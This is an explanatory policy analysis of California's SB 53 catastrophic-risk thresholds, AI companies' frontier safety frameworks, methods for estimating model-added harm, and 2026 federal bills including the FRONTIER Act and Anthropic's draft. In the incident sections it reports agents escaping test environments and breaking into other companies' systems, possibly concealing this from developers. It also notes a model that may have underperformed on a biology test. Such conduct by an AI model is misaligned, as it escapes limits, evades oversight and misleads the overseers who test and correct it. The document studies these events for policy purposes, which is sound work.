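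Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, in *What California's New AI Safety Law Means for Developers*, reports the opposite objection from industry groups, that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk too broadly. Part of the disagreement may come from careless summaries. Iwry and the Future of Privacy Forum both list the casualty and damage figures, help with weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control as if any one of them were enough. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped a test environment and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk. The statute is far narrower because it requires both the listed conduct and harm above a threshold.

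An analyst for Chamber of Progress, quoted in Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This accurately describes most of the penalties, but it is a poor objection to a law meant to prevent deaths, because a penalty that depended on tangible harm would always come too late for the first victims.

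The objection that the risks are speculative is stronger, but it applies to only part of the definition. Large attacks of the kinds it covers have already happened without frontier AI, including the sarin attack, the anthrax letters and NotPetya, though it is uncertain how much a model would add to them. Loss of control on a scale that could kill 51 people has no comparable precedent.

### Other laws and the price of passage

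Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that SB 53 was never meant to deal with every harm. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that other state measures concern companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California's SB 243, for example, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. Older laws already prohibit discrimination and consumer fraud. SB 53 leaves these duties in place because its text, as reproduced by AGORA, makes its obligations cumulative with those in other laws.

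The reply works well for ordinary harms that have an identifiable victim and an existing legal claim. It doesn't explain why the definition omits large cyberattacks that people direct. Criminal law can punish an attacker who is caught, but it doesn't require a developer to assess beforehand whether its model could help cause an attack like NotPetya. For failures like CrowdStrike's, customers have contracts, but these often cap what the supplier must pay. Both kinds of disaster would otherwise fall within SB 53's numerical thresholds, so a division between catastrophic and ordinary harms can't explain their exclusion.

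A more political defence is that only a narrow law could pass. Iwry thinks SB 53's drafters made considerable concessions to industry to improve the bill's chances of passing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law reflects what California's political process accepted, which was transparency and incident reporting without substantive safety mandates. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Anthropic gave technical assistance with the bill and Wiener talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* suggests that the law, even with its flaws, could be a model for other states. It adds that the real test will be whether the required reports contain useful information.

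Concessions probably helped SB 53 become law, but it is doubtful that the narrower definition did. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 with a wider conduct list and a catch-all, and Newsom criticised neither in his veto message. SB 53 also dropped the ban on release, the audits and the heavier penalties, any of which could have mattered more to him. The narrower definition did not win over the main trade groups either. They still wanted further changes in September 2025, although the committee warned that some might not have had time to update their positions.

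Support for the narrow version has since weakened. Mission Local reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after an attack in the summer of 2026. It also reports that Wiener believes SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack.

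## SB 53 in force, 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Since then, the largest AI developers have had to decide how to turn the thresholds of "more than 50 people" and "$1 billion" into tests and safeguards, and which events to report to the state. Anthropic was the first major company to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

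### What the companies published

Some AI companies had given figures for catastrophic harm before California did, and most of those figures were far higher. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined "severe harm" on almost the same scale. The exception was xAI, whose draft policy of February 2025 referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, close to the figures Wiener put into SB 53 that July.

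#### OpenAI

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy and in May 2026 added the *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Code of Practice. OpenAI warns in the new document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

The new document adopts California's numbers but mistakenly leaves out serious injuries, as the Assembly committee's synopsis did. It refers to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. The legal effect is small because OpenAI also says the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. But an employee who relied on the quoted wording alone could wrongly dismiss an attack with few deaths and many serious injuries.

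OpenAI doesn't use the casualty figure to decide when a model needs more safeguards. For that it uses tiers of capability, which describe what a model can do:

| | Middle tier | Top tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without people |
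| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against fairly well defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |

These tiers closely follow the "High" and "Critical" levels in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote with thousands of victims in mind. Lowering the figure from thousands to 50 therefore changed the definition of the risk but hardly changed OpenAI's tests, and did not make them more sensitive. This may be harmless, since a novice who can make a known agent might kill 60 people or 6,000.

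The document also goes beyond SB 53 by covering mass manipulation and models that help people carry out large cyberattacks, which California's conduct list omits. The European Code includes both. Since SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, California could in principle fine OpenAI for neglecting a danger that the statute's definition leaves out. OpenAI could answer that it wrote those parts for European law, and no court has considered the point.

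OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. This promise resembles a ban on release, which SB 53 does not include, but OpenAI publishes no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added lower levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". The framework contains no casualty or damage figures, and the company doesn't describe it as its SB 53 framework.

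Google DeepMind doesn't define "significant" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell which level a chemical attack with 60 casualties would fall under. The framework has no lower level for cyberattacks. A cyberattack that did $1.5 billion of damage would meet California's threshold, but if Google DeepMind considered that damage significant and not severe, a model capable of the attack would not reach any level in the framework.

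When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies' public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards. If they do, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't allow this reasoning, because information available only from other foundation models doesn't count as public. But the act lets each developer decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, and a developer can use the same reasoning when making that decision.

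#### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Like OpenAI, Anthropic separates its legal duties from its own policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sets out capability tiers for evaluating models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says SB 53 ensures that companies can't quietly abandon their safety practices later. That is true of promises in the compliance framework, but a company can more easily drop a promise once it has moved it into its voluntary policy.

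Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, and loss of control. It does not cover radiological or nuclear weapons, which are on SB 53's conduct list. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced the current version and called it significantly more rigorous than the original.

xAI (2025) stated in its first framework for SB 53 that the document complied with the act. By the following June, xAI (2026) had organised its risks around the European Code and described harms by what they affect, such as public health or fundamental rights.

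An earlier xAI policy set numerical limits on the model's behaviour. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check these limits far more easily than a forecast of deaths. But the limits have no clear relation to casualties, because a model that answers 1 in 25 restricted questions would meet the first limit and might still give a terrorist the information needed for an attack.

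| Company | Earlier figure for catastrophic or severe harm | How the 2026 approach describes the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Risk areas and capability tiers |
| Google DeepMind | None | Capabilities that could lead to "severe" or "significant" harm |
| Meta | None | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" in three areas |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, with capability tiers |
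| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Kinds of harm, following the European Code |

#### How precise the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth only partly explains the low scores.

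The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and they predate the 2026 documents. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies in the table had since published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that the documents sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

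### Estimating whether a model crosses the threshold

A company that tests capabilities still needs some way to connect them with casualties or damage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe how to do it. They begin with a scenario, such as criminals using a model to break into company networks, and multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

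They do the calculation once for a world without the model and once for a world with it, then subtract to find the harm the model adds. A model can add harm by attracting more attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making successful attacks worse.

Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a chemical attack that would kill or seriously injure 400 people, and that the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected casualties rise from 0.8 to 4 a year, an increase of 3.2. The chance of at least one successful attack in a given year rises from about 0.2% to about 1%.

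Under SB 53, the 400 casualties from one attack exceed the threshold, and the expected total of 4 doesn't matter. A fivefold rise in the chance of success is good evidence that the model would "materially contribute". The developer, and later perhaps a court, decides whether a 1% yearly chance makes the risk "foreseeable and material".

#### Estimating the chance of success

The chance of success is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages and multiply the probabilities of the stages when all of them are necessary. If a plan has three stages with success chances of 50%, 10% and 20%, the plan has a 1% chance of success. A model that makes the 50% stage certain raises the total to 2%, while one that raises the 10% stage to 50% raises the total to 5%. Help with the hardest stage therefore matters most, and a test of general knowledge may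 not measure that help.

Attackers sometimes have alternatives, such as several ways to obtain a material. If one route has a 10% chance of working and another, independent route has a 20% chance, an attacker who can try both has a 28% chance of success. An assessment that considers only one route would make the model look safer than it is.

The developer must also consider who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by a factor that is 1 for public access over the internet and lower when only approved customers have access. The factor can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards.

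#### Results for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

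The $67.9 billion estimate and California's $1 billion threshold measure different things. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, while the estimate is a total for a year of attacks, and its baseline includes spending on security. About 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, which do little damage per incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a reference point. People also direct many of these crimes, so those crimes would fall outside the conduct list even if one did enough damage.

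The estimate also doesn't include how AI helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, including the factors for restricted access, and they describe the results as illustrative.

One proposed trigger for stronger safeguards uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network instead of the dollar figures. A model reaches the trigger if, within a fixed computing budget, it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model completed the attack before 2026. That year OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A test like this is much easier to audit than a forecast of damage, but passing it doesn't show that a model could cause a $1 billion disaster.

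Anterola and colleagues use the same two models to show why common thresholds matter. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's more capable model triggered nothing under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no cyber threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because it leaves out the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence.

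#### No figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce a defensible number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that no one can observe how many groups try, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but they have no past outcomes to check their estimates against.

The available tests also give mixed results. Leading models score around 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for experts. In Anthropic's trials, people with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97 times. Testers then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. In an earlier experiment at the research organisation RAND, access to the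 chatbots of the time made no statistically significant difference to how viable attack plans were.

Most attackers still struggle to obtain materials, stabilise an agent and spread it, so better advice on planning may add little. Anterola and colleagues warn that these barriers are weakening as AI begins to assist with laboratory work. Their proposed trigger for biology is meant for disasters with far more than 50 casualties, so a developer that relied on it could miss attacks that SB 53 covers.

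#### Dangers nobody has listed

Ziosi and colleagues point out that a company must think of a scenario before it can estimate the risk, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other companies build around it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Existing standards for AI risk management offer limited help because they were written mainly for systems with narrow purposes.

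Stelling and colleagues scored most companies' frameworks close to zero on their plans to find previously unknown risks. A developer could apply the formula carefully to the scenarios it knows about and still publish an assessment that omits the danger most likely to kill more than 50 people.

### The missing probability

SB 53 doesn't specify a probability, so a model that creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people (an expected toll of 10) can pose a catastrophic risk. A model that creates an even chance of an attack that kills 40 people and injures nobody can't, even though its expected toll is higher, at 20.

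The 40-death case depends on an unrealistically exact forecast. An attack that kills 40 people will often seriously injure at least 11 more, which is enough to meet the threshold. And if an attack, once it happens, has a one-in-ten chance of causing more than 50 casualties, the model creates a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, which is 50 times the chance of disaster in the 10,000-death case.

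A developer should therefore estimate a range of outcomes, because a best guess of 40 casualties would leave out most of the legally relevant risk. SB 53 doesn't require a range, and it doesn't set a minimum probability for a scenario to count. One company could investigate every scenario with a chance above one in a million, another could ignore anything below one in a hundred, and both could claim to have applied the same definition.

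OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its public framework doesn't contain the estimates or the probability at which it would refuse to release a model. Publishing them would let outsiders see whether the company treats a small chance of 10,000 deaths as seriously as a large chance of 60 deaths.

### Agents that left their test environments

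Events in summer 2026 tested the reporting rules. In July, OpenAI's models escaped and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had left test environments and broken into other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report.

These were losses of control in the ordinary sense, but they probably weren't critical safety incidents under SB 53 unless someone was hurt. Two of the statute's four kinds of incident, tampering with model weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury. No catastrophic risk had obviously materialised, since nobody reported casualties or damage near the thresholds.

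The remaining possibility is deception of the developer. An agent that gets out through a software flaw hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. If it concealed what it was doing, the developer might also point to the exemption for tests designed to elicit such behaviour. That defence would be weak if the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than to elicit deception of the developer. Even if the defence failed, the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

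Here the conduct list was not the obstacle. A model that attacks an outside company without meaningful human oversight is doing something on the list. The casualty and damage thresholds exclude the event from the definition of catastrophic risk, and the injury requirement excludes it from the rule on loss of control. SB 1047, whose reporting rule required no injury, would probably have covered it. (The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also has a broader definition of an incident.)

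In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would close only part of the gap. The proposal defines catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, but would still have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone, the developer might still have no duty to report it, unless the agents had deceived the developer.

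#### Whether California knows

Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it reported its incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't easily find out, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses explains. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, and may make companies more willing to report doubtful cases. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company reported an event confidentially or decided it didn't have to.

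California could also learn of such events through the confidential summaries that large developers submit on the risks of using their models internally. If a test showed that a model could escape and attack other systems, a serious assessment ought to include that result. But a quarterly summary could arrive long after an affected company needed help.

#### The European response

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI had told the AI Office about its incident and that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

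The Commission didn't need to find a single injury, let alone 51 casualties, before asking questions. But the planned investigations don't settle the dispute over whether the AI Act applies to models under test.

### Enforcement and verification

By early December 2026, California's Attorney General did not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The best-known alleged breach concerned a company's promises, not the casualty threshold. In February, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

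Disputes like this are likely to recur because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A company can clearly break a promise to apply a particular safeguard at a particular test score, but probably not a promise to act "as appropriate." SB 53 therefore puts the companies with the most precise commitments at the greatest risk of a fine, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

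Even a clear breach may go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The February allegation is consistent with this argument, since it came from a private group that compared OpenAI's public documents.

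*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, is more optimistic about the act's design. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own practices, and public bodies then check their claims. Scott Singer was the paper's lead writer, and one contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

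The "verify" half is still weak. Wiener dropped the independent audits from the bill, and the Carnegie analysis says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. It also calls for the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It cites models that found unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and consequential. This concern is well founded if the current definition leaves out the events of the summer.

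The Carnegie analysis also identifies choices California still has in implementing the act, including how much detail to expect in frameworks and how to sort incoming incident reports. More detailed frameworks would help the Attorney General identify breaches, but better sorting would help only with reported incidents.

### Reports due at the start of 2027

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires several official reports around 1 January 2027:

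- **Department of Technology:** its first recommendations on the scope thresholds, but not the harm thresholds, due by that date.
- **Office of Emergency Services:** an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, starting on that date.
- **Attorney General:** an annual report on what covered employees have disclosed, also starting on that date.
- **CalCompute consortium:** a plan for the state's public computing cluster, due by that date if the legislature has provided the money.

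The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must combine and anonymise their information, so readers may not learn which companies were involved. The incident report will be the first official account of how often developers have used the reporting system. It won't include escapes that developers didn't report because they judged them to be outside the definition. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened in 2026, or that models broke into other companies' systems without injuring anyone.

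## Federal bills and liability proposals, 2026

California, New York and Illinois use their casualty and damage thresholds mainly to determine what a company must document. In 2026, members of Congress, an AI company and a safety group proposed going further with nearly the same figures. Some proposals would let the federal government shut down a model, and others would set out who pays after a disaster.

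### The FRONTIER Act's definition

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*FRONTIER Act*) on 23 July 2026. The bill repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the single-incident wording.

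The federal bill's main change is to the item on weapons. California's version covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal bill adds cyber weapons and covers any assistance that is "not publicly available", even if it isn't expert-level.

Adding cyber weapons fills most of the gap for cyberattacks that people direct. If Russian officers had used a frontier model to write NotPetya, the bill would have covered that risk even though people chose when to release it, provided the property damage exceeded $1 billion. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so developers could dispute whether the term includes tools that security researchers also use for testing.

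The words "not publicly available" may create a new gap. Elsewhere in the definition, information doesn't count as public if the only other source is another company's foundation model, but the item on weapons lacks this qualification. A developer could therefore argue that its model's help with a nerve agent is publicly available because anyone can get the same help from a rival's chatbot.

The bill defines reportable incidents much more broadly than SB 53 does. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would have 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The breakouts of agents from their test environments in summer 2026 would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. As under SB 53, though, discovering that a model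 had helped someone make a biological weapon wouldn't clearly count as an incident until somebody released the weapon.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that concealed an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

State laws let each developer decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. The FRONTIER Act would instead set a test for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the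 probability and size of both.

This test uses probability, which the state definitions include only through the words "foreseeable and material". An assessor might have to weigh 10 expected deaths against the model's likely benefits to medicine, business and other fields. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh lives against money or whether benefits to shareholders count.

The harm threshold also favours the developer, because the comparison counts benefits of any size, including a few minutes saved by each of a hundred million users, but only harms that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model were likely to contribute to many separate accidents, each killing 20 people, none of those deaths would count against it. Because benefits tend to grow with a model's capabilities, a more useful model could carry more risk and still pass.

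If an assessment is unfavourable, the assessor recommends corrections, and the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether those steps are enough. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the assessment. An unfavourable assessment doesn't automatically take a model off the market. Under the bill, regulations would set when corrective action becomes compulsory.

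### The power to suspend a model

The strongest provision would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to the whole model or only to some users or uses, and would normally extend to modified versions. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and anyone who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years.

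The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, that lasts no more than 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. Once the order is issued, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the request. If both use all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

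Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A federal court in Washington, D.C., could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the number 50. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On one reading, a risk is "present" if it exists today, even if an attack might be years away. The Secretary could then suspend a model on sale that created a 1% yearly chance of an attack with 400 casualties. The developer would argue that this reading gives "imminent" no effect, and that the harm itself has to be close. The developer's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word and the heading of an emergency power. But it would limit the power to attacks already under way or nearly so, when suspending the model might no longer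 help.

To suspend a model, the Secretary must also find a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. If agents broke into other companies' systems and hurt nobody, the government would learn of it within 72 hours but could not suspend the model without that finding. The bill requires a technical assessment for a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for conducting one. If the department published no methods, it would not have to do the assessment, and developers would not know how it estimates casualties.

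The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. For smaller risks, an agency could still use any suitable powers it has under other laws. It could act against a model that threatened 40 people, for example, but would have to leave one that threatened 400 to the Secretary of Commerce.

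### What officials and states could change

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This is odd, because more efficient training is a reason to lower the computing threshold. The Under Secretary must review these thresholds at least every two years and take inflation into account. The bill doesn't explicitly let any official change the harm threshold, and it doesn't index the $1 billion to inflation.

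Under the federal clause, states could no longer impose new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, or incident reports. That would displace most of the three state laws. The harm threshold partly limits this effect, as it does with local rules in California, because a state could still require disclosures about dangers too small to be catastrophic. States would have less freedom to require incident reports, because the clause covers safety and security incidents generally. They could also keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules to protect children, and rules for companies that use AI.

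The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have moved beyond introduction by early December 2026. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who thought only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing, had a chance of passing before 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

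### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a federal power to "block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developers earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic then turned its ideas into a draft bill for a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy and reported on it on 16 October.

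The draft uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how the blocking power would work. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developer, would examine the developer and its models. An evaluator that found a qualifying risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

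| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same |
| Who orders the suspension | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, on the Commerce Department's evidence |
| What else the government must show | The risk is "present or impending" | The threat is imminent and no alternative would prevent it |
| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | 45 days |
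| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) is the source for the draft's computing threshold and how long an order lasts, and *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (Novara Media, 2026) is the source for the requirement to rule out alternatives. The draft covers more models than the FRONTIER Act but makes each one harder to stop.

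#### An acceptable body count

Most of the public anger concerned the number. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' complaint that the draft would let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". The headline of Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) made the same point more bluntly. TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently weren't a problem. (Fifty deaths wouldn't have been enough either, since the definition requires more than 50 casualties, though any serious injuries would count towards the total.)

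Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the thresholds "directly from existing standards in California law". Novara Media reports that he said the draft wouldn't excuse companies from liability or stop the government from using other tools. But he also accepted that it might be "time to re-evaluate thresholds". Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

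Cimino was right about where the figures came from, but California uses them for a different purpose. Under SB 53, a developer that wrongly forecasts 40 casualties leaves a scenario out of a document. Under the draft, a judge who accepted the same forecast would have to allow the release. Legislators did not explain why they chose the 50-person figure for SB 53, and that law cannot block a model, so its use of the figure is little evidence of whether the figure suits a power to block releases.

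The charge that Anthropic wanted to permit 50 deaths is unfair. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, points out that a threshold for using one legal power doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. Families of 40 victims could still sue, and prosecutors could still charge whoever carried out the attack. The number would rarely decide a case by itself, because a model that could help someone kill 49 people could usually help them kill 51. Neely's concern that companies drafting their own rules tend to set a standard they can meet is harder to answer.

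The remaining conditions are probably harder to meet. The Commerce Department would have to show that the threat was imminent and that nothing short of a block would prevent the catastrophe. If a developer offered to add a new filter or limit access to fewer customers, the department would have to prove that neither would work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a post that Novara Media quotes, called this an "absurdly high bar" and thought the draft would leave people less safe than no law at all.

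That stronger conclusion depends on what powers the government would lose. TechSpot reports that under the draft no other federal department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The reported clause is hard to reconcile with Cimino's assurance about other tools, unless he meant tools that don't suspend a model. The draft would also override tougher state laws. But officials' current powers are uncertain, and none was written for frontier models, so a clear power with a strict test could still be an improvement in an emergency.

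Cimino also defended the draft by saying it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether some newer ideas could become legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

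A jump in capability would trigger the waiting period, so nobody would have to forecast a death toll first. A power to block training would need a test like this even more than a power to block release would, because nobody can examine the finished model before training ends. A forecast of 51 casualties at that stage would rest mostly on guesses about what the model might be able to do.

### Latta's amendment on cooperation between companies

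In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let companies share information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" and agree to postpone or limit the training or release of models to reduce it. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to delay a product, even for safety reasons.

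The definition of that risk has six parts and contains no casualty or damage figure. AI poses a covered risk if it could:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure in a way likely to have a significant effect on security, the economy or public health;
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
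- improve AI capabilities autonomously, with a reasonable risk of any of those results;
- fall into the hands of certain foreign governments, or be developed by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- be open to theft, copying or tampering that would create a substantial risk of most of these dangers or benefit those governments.

The part on infrastructure could cover a mistake like CrowdStrike's because it doesn't require an attack. SB 53's conduct list leaves out such mistakes. The part on self-improving AI has no equivalent in the state definitions, though a self-improving model might eventually meet those definitions by evading control.

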